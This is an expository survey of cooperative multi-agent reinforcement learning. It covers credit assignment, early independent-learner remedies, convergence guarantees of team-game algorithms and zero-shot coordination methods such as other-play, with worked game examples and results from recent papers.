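A shared reward measures how well the team did, but not what each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment. Suppose each of n agents does its own job either well, which adds 1 to the team's reward, or badly, which adds nothing. The agents don't need to coordinate, because doing the job well is always better. But while they learn, they all choose at random, so the others' choices add noise to each agent's reward.

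That noise has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, while the agent's own choice always makes a difference of 1. The table shows the number of times the agent must try each action, 2(n − 1), before the expected difference between its two averages is twice the standard error.

| Agents | Standard deviation of the noise | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 198 |
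| 1,000 | 15.8 | 1,998 |

An agent that saw only its own result would need to try each action once. Learning from the team's reward becomes much harder if the team earns 1 only when every agent does its job well. If ten agents each choose at random, with equal probability, between doing their job well and doing it badly, one agent's choice affects the reward in only one round in 512 on average.

Unlike relative overgeneralisation, this noise averages out with enough trials. But both problems arise because an agent records the rewards of many joint actions under one action of its own. Fulda and Ventura identify this as the cause of what they call action shadowing, in which agents miss a good joint action because another individual action looks better.

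A designer can reduce the noise by changing the rewards. Matignon and colleagues describe two requirements from work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. An agent's reward should rise only when the team's does, and it should depend mainly on the agent's own actions. One reward that meets both is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if the agent had done its job badly. In the example above, this equals the agent's own contribution, without noise. The subtracted amount depends only on the other agents' actions, so the new game is a potential game with the team's reward as its potential, and it has the same equilibria, including the worse ones. The designer must also be able to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

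### Early remedies

Between 2000 and 2016, researchers tried to fix independent learning by changing how agents treat low rewards. Later work moved to neural networks and to training that gives agents more information than they have when they act, so the earlier methods are now mainly of historical interest. But they show clearly what information a learner needs.

In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed optimistic learners, which remember only the highest reward each action has brought and treat any lower reward as the result of a partner's mistake. In the climbing game, agent 1 ends up with values of 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and agent 2 with 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. The penalty game needs another rule, because A and C both have a highest reward of 10. Under this rule, an agent changes its policy only when it finds a reward strictly higher than its previous best.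 If the team first earns 10 with (A, A), both agents adopt A in that round, and neither switches after a later 10 from (C, C).

Optimism fails when rewards are random, because optimistic learners can't distinguish luck from good coordination. In a variant of the climbing game by Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko, when both agents play B, they earn 14 or 0 with equal probability, still averaging 7. Optimistic learners remember the 14, so they rank B above A and settle for an average of 7.

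Later methods were less optimistic. In hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, an agent uses a learning rate α when a reward is higher than expected and a smaller rate β when it is lower. If β is a tenth of α and both are small, agent 1's values in the original climbing game against a random partner settle near 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. A therefore has the highest value, whereas it has the lowest under ordinary averaging.

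Lenient learners, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke proposed in 2006, ignore most low rewards from an action at first, and fewer as they try that action more often. They start out close to optimistic learners and end up averaging their rewards. A frequency-based method, first proposed by Kapetanakis and Kudenko and later revised by Matignon and colleagues, keeps the average and highest reward of each action and weights the highest by how often the agent receives it.

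The table shows the value that each method gives to A and B in the random variant when the partner plays the matching action.

| Method | Value of A (true average 11) | Value of B (true average 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 11 | 7 |
| Optimistic | 11 | 14 |
| Hysteretic, β = α/10 | 11 | 12.7 |
| Lenient | 11 | falls from 14 towards 7 |
| Frequency-based | 11 | 10.5 |

The hysteretic learner is still wrong about B, so a pair that has settled on B has no incentive to switch. The frequency-based method ranks the actions correctly, but only by a small margin, and it was designed for one-shot games. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because they found the settings too hard to tune. Wei and Luke then developed a version of lenient learning for games with many states, which usually needs at most one setting changed. In their comparison, it ranked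 among the best methods more often than any other method.

### What experiments in 2026 found

Researchers now test coordination with neural networks and larger tasks, and some of their results separate what agents fail to learn from what they could never do alone. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents a private random number between 0 and 1. The team earned 1 if only the two agents with the highest numbers acted, and lost 1 otherwise. A second version added a penalty of 0.5 if two agents with numbers within 0.1 of each other both acted. The new method succeeded in about 96% of rounds in both versions. Other methods succeeded in 23% to 45% of rounds without the penalty, and in only 10% to 25% on such tasks with a penalty.

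Most of this gap comes from the new method letting agents exchange information before they act, rather than from bad learning by the other methods. Without that exchange, each agent can only compare its own number with a threshold. If all of them act when their number is above ⅔, exactly two act about 32.9% of the time, and those are always the right two. The weakest of the other methods reached 23%, and the shortfall of about ten percentage points from this rule is a failure of learning. With the penalty, the shared threshold that earns the most reward still picks the right two agents about 30% of the time, so results of 10% to 25% again suggest that the agents learned worse policies than they could have.

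Gupta and colleagues also calculate that when five agents choose independently whether to act, the probability that exactly two act is at most 34.6%. This limit holds only if all five act with the same probability. If their policies may differ, agents 1 and 2 can always act and the others never, so exactly two act every time.

Learning the values of joint actions may not help either. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators to chase two prey on two small grids, with different limits on speed and stamina. They compared independent Q-learning with a central version in which each team learned one table of values for its joint actions. Each central agent chose its own action by averaging the table over its partner's possible actions. The central version did worse as predator and as prey on both grids. The difference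 was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the smaller grid and in all 24 on the larger one.

The predators averaged over their partner's actions, the same step that misleads joint-action learners in the climbing game. When they instead played the best joint action in the table, the time they needed to make two captures fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7 in one small-grid setting with faster prey. On the larger grid, this change made them slower in every setting. In at least 80% of the situations the team met there, it had never tried the joint action with the highest value in the table, so that value was usually an untested estimate.

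The larger grid also shows that such comparisons can depend on how learners break ties. When independent learners broke ties by taking the first action on their list, they beat central learners in five of six settings when each method played against itself. When both methods broke ties at random, the result reversed in four of those settings. The study is not a pure test of team games, because two teams compete, each independent learner receives its own reward, and one predator can catch prey alone.

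*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that separate learning does well when measured by behaviour. It compared methods on a foraging task in which agents sometimes have to lift food together. With two agents, independent Q-learning earned nearly the same as a method that trains with a central value estimate (0.994 versus 0.984), but had 65% fewer failed attempts to lift food. This is compatible with the results of the selection game, because foragers can see when a partner has arrived, whereas agents in the selection game need to know numbers that only others have seen.

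Cardei and colleagues also show that reward can hide poor coordination. In another of their tasks, agents choose jobs at the same time. If several pick the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between two methods, the rewards were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those 121, one method wasted at least twice as many turns as the other. A penalty for picking the same job cut the conflict rate by 22% for one method and by 4% for independent Q-learning, while the reward for the task itself changed by less than 0.4%.

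Penalties therefore seem to help in one study and hurt in another, probably because agents avoid them in different ways. An agent can avoid a conflict over a job by picking another job, but in the selection game it avoids the penalty by staying out, which is often the wrong choice.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) treats disagreement between the agents' value estimates as a warning sign. Agents with the same reward should estimate about the same total reward from the same situation. The method adds up the differences between the agents' highest Q-values and flags a starting situation if the sum is larger than in about 90% of a sample. An episode counts as a failure if its reward falls in roughly the lowest 5% for randomly chosen starts.

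The sign is useful in some tasks. In one, an agent that cannot move must tell another which landmark to go to. When the two agents had separate networks, 11.4% of flagged starts ended in failure, against 5.0% of random ones. But in a task where three agents with a shared network spread out over landmarks, flagged starts failed 3.4% of the time, less often than random ones. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, flagged and random starts did not differ significantly in failure rate, and 63% to 85% of failures never showed a large gap.

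Agents that see different things can disagree about value without either being wrong. In the CHSH game, if both agents follow the optimal policy of always answering 0, agent 1 expects to win for certain when it sees x = 0, while agent 2 expects to win half the time when it sees y = 1. Agents can also agree after settling on a worse equilibrium, as when two agents settle on B in the 10/7/0 game and both expect 7. A test that counts only low rewards as failures would also miss most of the wasted turns that Cardei and colleagues measured, because the teams that wasted them earned nearly the same reward as the others.

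## Which learning methods are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium or the optimum?

A few learning methods for team games provably reach the best joint policy, but only if the agents see one another's actions, the game has no randomness, or the agents have an extremely long time to learn. The methods that designers use on large tasks improve the policies step by step and are guaranteed to reach only an equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Almost all of the proofs for both kinds of method assume that every agent sees the state.

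### Estimating the value of every joint action

If each agent sees the state and everyone's actions, it can estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the team earns by playing joint action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best joint action is the one with the highest Q. When several joint actions tie, the agents could follow a convention, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. This can fail if each agent receives its own noisy version of the reward. Suppose (A, A) and (B, B) are both worth 10. If agent 1 estimates 10.1 and 9.9, and agent 2 estimates 9.9 and 10.1, neither sees a tie, so agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B.

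Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), solved this problem with a method they call optimal adaptive learning:

1. Each agent estimates Q from its own experience.
2. In each state it builds a "virtual game", which pays 1 for every joint action whose Q is within a tolerance of the highest and 0 for all others.
3. The tolerance shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation error. Eventually the virtual game pays 1 for exactly the optimal joint actions.
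4. Each agent draws a random sample from its memory of recent joint actions in that state. It plays a best response to the others' sampled actions in the virtual game, breaking ties at random.
5. If the sample includes an optimal joint action, and the others have consistently played their parts of one, the agent instead repeats its own part of the most recent optimal joint action.

For the climbing game, the virtual game gives a reward of 1 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else, which removes the penalties that drive ordinary learners away from A. If both agents have settled on B, the reward stays 0 when either one changes its action alone, so every action is a best response. The agents then choose at random until both happen to play A.

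Wang and Sandholm prove that agents using their algorithm converge to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team Markov game with finitely many states and actions. The agents must reduce exploration slowly enough to keep trying every joint action, and they must remember many more past joint actions than they sample. The main drawback is that the table of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

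Distributed Q-learning extends Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic learners, which ignore low rewards, to games with many steps without needing the joint table. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that it provably reaches the optimum when rewards and transitions are deterministic but, like the optimistic learners, performs poorly when they are random.

### Exploring until every agent is satisfied

Yongacoglu and colleagues designed a method for stochastic games in which each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. They describe their proof as the first that such learners are guaranteed to reach the optimum in Markov teams. They work with costs, but the description below uses rewards.

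1. Play is divided into long exploration phases, which begin and end at the same time for all agents. During a phase, each agent keeps one deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions.
2. Since the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning gives it reliable values.
3. At the end of the phase, the agent calculates a score by adding up, over all states, the Q-values of the actions its policy prescribes.
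4. It compares this score with its aspiration level, which is its best score in the last W phases minus a small tolerance.
5. If the score reaches the aspiration level, the agent is content. It keeps its policy if that is a best response and otherwise may switch to one. With a small probability c, it picks a policy at random instead.
6. If the score falls short, the agent is discontented and picks a random policy with a much larger probability d.
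7. The agent resets its Q-values, and the next phase begins.

The aspiration level lets the team escape a bad equilibrium. When both agents play B in the 10/7/0 game, neither gains by switching alone. But if they remember earning 10 in an earlier phase, their current score of 7 falls below their aspiration level, and both start to explore.

To see why the team spends most of its time at the optimum, suppose that agents are content exactly when the joint policy is optimal. With n agents, the team leaves the optimum only if at least one agent experiments, which happens with probability at most nc per phase. From any other joint policy, all the agents may experiment at once and pick their parts of an optimal joint policy. If each agent has N policies, this happens with probability at least (d/N)ⁿ. In the long run the team must leave the optimum as often as it returns, so

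share of phases away from the optimum ≤ nc / (nc + (d/N)ⁿ)

This share shrinks as c gets smaller. In the 10/7/0 game with d = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the team leaves the optimum with probability at most 0.002 and returns with probability at least 0.25² = 0.0625, so it is away for at most 3.1% of phases. With c = 0.01, the bound is 24%.

Real agents don't know whether the joint policy is optimal, so the proof shows that their contentment is almost always an accurate substitute for that knowledge. The phases must be long enough for accurate scores, and W must be long enough that the agents have visited an optimal policy within their memory. W must also be finite, because a lucky estimate could otherwise set an aspiration that no policy can meet. Under these conditions, the joint policy is optimal in the long run with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The agents never settle permanently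 because they never stop experimenting.

### What reaching the optimum costs in time

Content agents rarely experiment, by design, but they need these experiments to find the optimum if they haven't seen it yet. If two agents in the 10/7/0 game start at B and have never tried A together, both are content with 7. With c = 0.001, they both pick A in the same phase with probability 0.0005², or on average once in 4 million phases.

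The proof's condition on the memory is even stricter. For a 90% guarantee with these settings, W must be at least 85 million phases. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations by Yongacoglu and colleagues worked with a W of 30 or 50. Their game has two agents, two states and two actions, and each phase lasts 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The agents do best by matching each other and the state, but the game also has three worse deterministic equilibria. With c = 0.05, the joint policy was optimal in 24% to 65% of phases, depending on the version of the method. With c = 0.001, it was optimal in 91% to 98%.

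That game has only 16 deterministic joint policies. With 10 states instead of two, each agent has 1,024 policies, and the pair has about a million. Even if discontented agents always chose at random, they would find a single best joint policy about once in a million phases, or 10 billion steps with phases of 10,000 steps. Some of this searching is unavoidable. If only one joint action out of 10²⁰ earns a reward, no learner can find it without trying an enormous number of joint actions. The problem is still hard in the worst case even when agents have a compact description of the rewards.

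In another version of the method, a designer who knows roughly what the team can achieve can shorten the search by giving every agent a fixed aspiration level between the best and next-best joint policy scores. Agents that are content can then gradually stop experimenting, and they converge to an optimal joint policy with probability 1.

### Splitting the joint value into parts

Many practical methods keep the idea of a joint value but restrict its form, so that agents don't need a table of every joint action. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2018, the joint value is a sum of one value per agent:

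Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

In QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues published the same year, the joint value can be any function of the agents' separate values that never falls when one of them rises. Both forms let the agents train together and act separately, because the joint value is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value.

A sum of per-agent values can represent a team whose members do separate jobs and earn the total. It cannot represent a reward of 1 that two agents earn only if both do their jobs, but QMIX can, because doing one's job never lowers the reward. Neither can represent the 10/7/0 game, where A is better than B if the partner plays A but worse if the partner plays B. QMIX requires the ranking of each agent's actions to stay the same whatever the others do.

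A poor fit can still identify the best joint action. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the best fit of either form to the 10/7/0 game ranks (A, A) highest. The choice is wrong in the version of the game with a third action, C, which makes A look risky. The table compares that game's rewards with the least-squares fits when all nine joint actions are equally common.

| Joint action | Reward | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotone fit (QMIX) |
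|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 10 | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| Both play B | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Both play C | 0 | −10.8 | −13.3 |
| One plays A, one B | 0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| One plays A, one C | −20 | −7.4 | −13.3 |
| One plays B, one C | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |

Under both fits the agents choose B and earn 7. For VDN this is relative overgeneralisation again, because each agent's fitted value for an action is, up to a constant, that action's average reward against a random partner. The result depends on the data. Giving more weight to joint actions with high rewards can make (A, A) rank highest, but agents that already favour B produce more data about B.

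These methods have no general guarantee of reaching the optimum. Training can lead to the right joint action when the true values fit the assumed form, and sometimes when they don't, but the designer can't tell from the method which case applies.

### Following the slope of the shared value

In independent policy gradient, each agent adjusts its own policy instead of estimating joint values. It works out how its value would change if it slightly raised the probability of each action in each state. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises its value fastest and moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. All agents do this at the same time.

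Leonardos and colleagues prove that this process reaches an approximate equilibrium in every Markov potential game. The slope of an agent's value with respect to its own probabilities equals the slope of the potential, so the agents' separate steps add up to one uphill step on the potential, which in a team game is J. As in the uphill search for an equilibrium of a one-shot game, the steps must eventually become very small, and the joint policy is then an approximate equilibrium.

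This last point is harder to prove when the game has many steps, because J is then not linear or even concave in one agent's probabilities, so an agent might be at a local maximum that is not the global one. Gradient dominance rules this out. It states that an agent can gain no more by changing its own policy than a constant times the largest gain its current gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts no gain, the agent's policy is therefore a best response to the other agents' policies.

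The property holds for each agent separately, but not for the team. In the 10/7/0 game, neither agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy alone at either the randomised equilibrium or (B, B). With very small steps, the agents reach (A, A) if their initial probabilities of playing A sum to more than 14/17, and (B, B) if they sum to less. About 34% of randomly chosen starting points therefore lead to the worse equilibrium.

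If the agents know their exact slopes, the bound on the number of iterations needed to reach an ε-equilibrium is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the bound by 4. If they estimate their slopes from sampled play, the bound grows with 1/ε⁶, and halving ε multiplies it by 64. The bound for exact slopes also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which increases 100,000-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

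### Updating one agent at a time

Small steps make learning slow, but large simultaneous steps can lower the team's reward. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who choose numbers a₁ and a₂ and both receive a₁ × a₂. Each agent draws its number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and can change the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625.

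Agent 1 benefits from raising its mean because agent 2's mean is positive, while agent 2 benefits from lowering its mean because agent 1's is negative. Suppose each may move its mean by up to 1. If both move by 1 at the same time, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If agent 1 moves first, the reward rises to 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. Agent 2 then raises its mean to 1.25 because agent 1's mean is now positive, and the reward rises to about 0.94.

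This doesn't contradict the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues. If each agent had moved its mean by less than 0.5, simultaneous updates would also have raised the reward. But steps of exactly 0.25 would have taken both means to 0, where both agents' gradients are zero.

Kuba and colleagues base their method on the advantage of an action, which is how much more the team earns with that action than under its current policies. They prove that the advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' advantages, if the agents act in some order and each agent's advantage is calculated given the earlier agents' actions. If both agents in the 10/7/0 game choose by tossing fair coins, the team earns 4.25 on average. If agent 1 plays A instead, the average rises to 5, an advantage of 0.75. If agent 2 then also plays A, the reward rises to 10, an advantage of 5. The two advantages add up to 5.75,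 which is the difference between 10 and 4.25. Unlike VDN and QMIX, this decomposition makes no assumption about the form of the joint value.

In each round of learning, the agents update their policies one after another in random order:

1. The first agent looks for a policy with a high expected advantage, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
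2. The next agent does the same, taking the first agent's new policy as given, and so on.
3. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes exactly 0, so no agent has to accept a negative contribution.
4. J rises by at least the sum of the contributions, so it never falls.

Step 4 holds because the penalty accounts for the new states that the changed policies may reach. Such a limit on how far policies can change is called a trust region.

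By the second theorem, the sequence of joint policies has at least one limit point, and every limit point is a Nash equilibrium, provided every order of agents keeps a fixed positive probability. The proof also assumes that each agent plays every action with at least some fixed probability η, so a limit point is an equilibrium only among policies that respect this floor. With η = 0.05 in the 10/7/0 game, the better equilibrium earns 9.04, and an agent free to ignore the floor could raise this to 9.5 by always playing A. The theorem also allows the worse equilibrium, in which both agents play B with probability 0.95 and earn 6.34.

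The penalty makes updates too cautious for practical use. Its weight is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute advantage, so it equals 360M when γ = 0.9. Kuba and colleagues therefore built two approximate versions, which the proof doesn't cover exactly. HATRPO limits the average KL divergence of each update, and HAPPO clips the change in action probabilities. In three battles from a StarCraft II benchmark, every method they tested reached a 100% win rate, so those results don't show which is better. On simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents, HATRPO and HAPPO earned more reward than the earlier methods, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents.

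### Trust-region methods in 2026

Sequential updates have a weakness that becomes serious in large teams. The agents collect data under their old policies, so each agent after the first has to reweight the data to account for the earlier agents' updates. The weight is the product of the earlier agents' probability ratios, each being the new probability of the agent's action divided by the old one. If each of 19 earlier agents raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.75, a round in which they all took that action receives a weight of 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200.

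Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, show that the variance of the estimated advantage can grow exponentially with an agent's place in the update order. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance reached about a million. They cap the weight at 1, which biases the estimate but makes its variance independent of the number of agents. They prove that after K rounds the method gives an approximate equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

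In their experiments, capping the weight improved HATRPO in all nine robot tasks and all three StarCraft II battles. Capped HAPPO did best in two of the battles, but a method with simultaneous updates did slightly better in the third, which had 27 units against 30. The cap made little difference in simple tasks with at most three agents, as one would expect if the problem comes from multiplying many ratios.

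Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, change a different part of HATRPO, which limits every agent's policy change equally even though some agents have much more to gain from changing. Their two versions give the team one total limit to share. The first repeatedly picks the agent with the largest expected improvement per unit of KL divergence, and the second divides the limit in advance according to expected gains. They improved final performance over HATRPO by 25.2% and 22.5% respectively, but the first version's results had a 39% higher standard deviation.

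Another test used a game whose reward has a low peak near the starting point and a higher one further away. HATRPO stayed near the low peak, and both new versions reached the high one. This shows that how the limit is divided among the agents can decide where they end up, but the paper has no theorem about this, and a different reward function could favour equal limits.

As far as Le and Ta know, it is an open question whether trust-region methods can reach the optimum when the agents act independently. In the 10/7/0 game, Kuba and colleagues' exact method does not reach it from every starting point. If both agents start by playing B as often as the floor allows, neither can raise J alone, so neither changes its policy. A guarantee of reaching the optimum would need a special starting point or some form of joint exploration. If each agent instead sees the actions of those before it, the team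 can produce any joint behaviour that a single controller could, and Le and Ta report that earlier work proved convergence to the optimum in that case.

### Learning from a sample of a large population

A central agent in a very large system may be unable to observe every other agent. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies this problem with one global agent and n identical local agents. At each step, the global agent sees the states of only k randomly chosen local agents, and each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's. The team's reward is a global part plus the average of the local parts.

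The method first fixes the local agents' shared policy while the global agent learns a near-best response in a simulated system with only k local agents. It then fixes the global agent's policy while the local agents learn a better shared policy. It repeats these steps, adopting a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a set tolerance, and stops when neither side finds such an improvement. A sample of k agents represents the population with an error of about 1/√k. Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, the result is an approximate equilibrium whose error also shrinks at roughly this rate.

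The amount of data the method needs depends on k rather than n, so if k grows with the logarithm of n, the data requirement grows extremely slowly with the population. But the error then shrinks only like 1/√(log n), which is about 0.27 for a million agents before it is multiplied by large constants. For γ = 0.9, the error bound exceeds the largest total reward the team could earn unless the global agent samples more than 40,000 local agents. With smaller samples, the theorem shows how the error changes with k but doesn't guarantee a useful policy.

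### The guarantees compared

The table lists what each agent must observe while learning. A central computer that supplies estimates during training counts as an observation.

| Method | What each agent observes | Main assumptions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal adaptive learning (Wang and Sandholm) | State, all actions, own reward | Finite game; exploration fades slowly; long memory | Optimum, with probability 1 |
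| Distributed Q-learning | State, own action and reward | No randomness in rewards or transitions | Optimum |
| Aspiration learning (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | State, own action and reward | Synchronised long phases; long memory; agents can reach every state | Optimum, with probability near 1 at any late time |
| Independent policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | State, own action and reward | Potential game; small steps | Some approximate equilibrium |
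| Sequential trust regions (Kuba and colleagues) | State and joint advantage | Exact advantages; every action keeps positive probability | Some equilibrium among such policies |
| Capped trust regions (Le and Ta) | State and joint advantage | Finite game; suitable penalty | Some approximate equilibrium |
| Alternating learning with samples (Anand and Karmarkar) | Global agent: k local states; local agents: own state and global state | Identical local agents; simulator of the game | Some approximate equilibrium |

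### When any equilibrium is good enough

A guarantee of reaching an equilibrium is more useful when the reward is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Suppose drones photograph a disaster area, and the team earns 1 for each survivor who appears in at least one photo. Another photo never lowers the reward, and it adds less when other drones already cover the same people. In such a game, every equilibrium earns at least half of the optimum, as Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 for a wider class of games.

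1. Start from an equilibrium, and imagine that each drone takes its photo from the best joint plan in addition to its present one. The team now earns at least the optimum.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the extra photos add no more in total than the sum of what each would add if its drone took it instead of its present photo.
3. At an equilibrium, no drone can gain by switching. The photo from the best plan therefore adds no more than the drone's present photo does.
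4. By diminishing returns again, the amounts that the present photos add, each counted as if it were taken last, sum to at most the equilibrium reward.
5. The optimum is therefore at most twice the equilibrium reward.

No general bound can guarantee more than half of the optimum. Suppose drone 1 can photograph survivor X or survivor Y, and drone 2 can photograph X or an empty field. If drone 1 photographs X and drone 2 photographs the field, the team earns 1, and neither drone can raise this by changing its choice alone. If drone 1 photographs Y and drone 2 photographs X, the team earns 2.

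The drones can also reach at least half of the optimum without finding an equilibrium. If they choose one after another, each picking the photo that adds most to those already chosen, a similar argument gives the same bound after a single round. Neither result applies to the 10/7/0 game, because choosing A is worth more to an agent when its partner has also chosen A.

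## Why do teams trained apart fail together?

Agents can fail with partners they didn't train with, even if their learning method always finds a best joint policy. A game may have several best joint policies. Each is an equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees nothing when agent 1 plays its part of one and agent 2 plays its part of another. This happens to the two drivers in the country without traffic rules if one has learned to keep left and the other to keep right.

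Two-player games with opposed interests do not have this problem, because any optimal policy for one player works equally well with any optimal policy for the other. A program can therefore learn chess or Go by self-play, playing against copies of itself, and then play well against opponents it has never met. In a team game, a pair trained by self-play can come to rely on habits that no other pair shares.

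Researchers measure the damage with cross-play. They train two joint policies π and ρ in separate runs, exchange the partners and average the results:

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding training methods whose agents score well in cross-play without any practice together.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both earn its value, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine indistinguishable levers are worth 1 each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

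Each pair that trains by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1. Separately trained pairs settle on the same one only by chance, so agents from different runs match one time in nine.

| Rule that both agents follow | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever worth 1 | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| Pull the lever worth 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Strangers do better with the distinct lever because it is the only one they can both identify from the payoffs. Mixing the two rules does not help. If each stranger pulls the distinct lever with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, their expected payoff is J = 0.9r² + (1 − r)²/9, which is highest at r = 1. Even a distinct lever worth 0.12 would be the better choice, because picking at random among the other nine gives only 1/9 ≈ 0.11 on average.

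A program that maximises its self-play reward never chooses the 0.9 lever, because both agents pulling it is one of the game's worse equilibria. If one designer's agent pulls that lever and the other's is trained by self-play, the pair gets no reward. Two designers who both use self-play are therefore also in an equilibrium. Their agents average 0.11 together, and neither designer can improve on that by changing method alone.

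### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with partners that have randomly relabelled the game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rewards and dynamics unchanged. Exchanging two of the nine levers is a symmetry, but exchanging one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Other-play looks for the joint policy with the highest value of

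J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where the expectation averages over all symmetries φ with equal weight. The joint policy "both pull lever 3" scores only 1/9, because the relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine levers with equal probability. "Both pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9. To train for this objective, a designer can give each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode and then run an ordinary self-play method.

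Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give limited hints about colours and numbers, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged. In these early experiments, a self-play method scored 23.97 with training partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and an extra task, predicting which cards were playable, raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

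The designer must know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines the objective for any chosen group of relabellings, so the result depends on the designer's choice. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a benchmark in which two cooks prepare soup together, no single list of symmetries fits every kitchen, because they depend on the layout. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show how easily a designer can miss one. In a kitchen where other-play had earned a cross-play score of 47, they reached about 117 by centring each agent's view on itself. With the original view, agents had formed conventions about fixed positions, and relabelling the ingredients did not remove those conventions.

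Some conventions break no symmetry. One Hanabi agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours does not change that rule, but a partner trained separately has no way to guess it.

### Several best policies for strangers

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turn the designers' problem into a game of its own, the label-free coordination game:

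1. Each designer receives a copy of the same task with randomly renamed states, actions, observations and agents.
2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm on that copy and obtains a complete joint policy.
3. Each designer keeps only one agent's part and translates it back to the original names.
4. The agents play together once, and all the designers receive the team's reward.

This is a team game in which each policy is a learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play is the best algorithm for designers without common labels, but their proof assumed that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. Treutlein and colleagues show that more than one policy can maximise it.

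In their example, two agents each pull one of two identical levers, twice. A match earns 1 and a mismatch −1, and each agent sees the other's first choice before the second round. Since nothing distinguishes the levers, the agents can only choose at random in the first round, and again in the second if they mismatched. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, the most that other-play can achieve. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and earn −0.5 on average.

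Treutlein and colleagues repair other-play by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks the candidate policies so that all designers choose the same one. In their experiments, each designer trained up to 32 policies and kept the one that scored highest under a neural network whose random weights the designers had agreed on. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game. They take this result as a reason to doubt the formalism, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary ranking have agreed on an arbitrary convention.

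Treutlein and colleagues would sometimes reject every policy that maximises the other-play objective. In one variant of the game, one agent has an extra task, which makes the agents distinguishable. The best policies for other-play use this difference to decide which agent switches after a mismatch. Nothing in the game favours either choice, and Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both agents toss coins again, even though this earns less under the objective. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, and concede that the boundary is vague.

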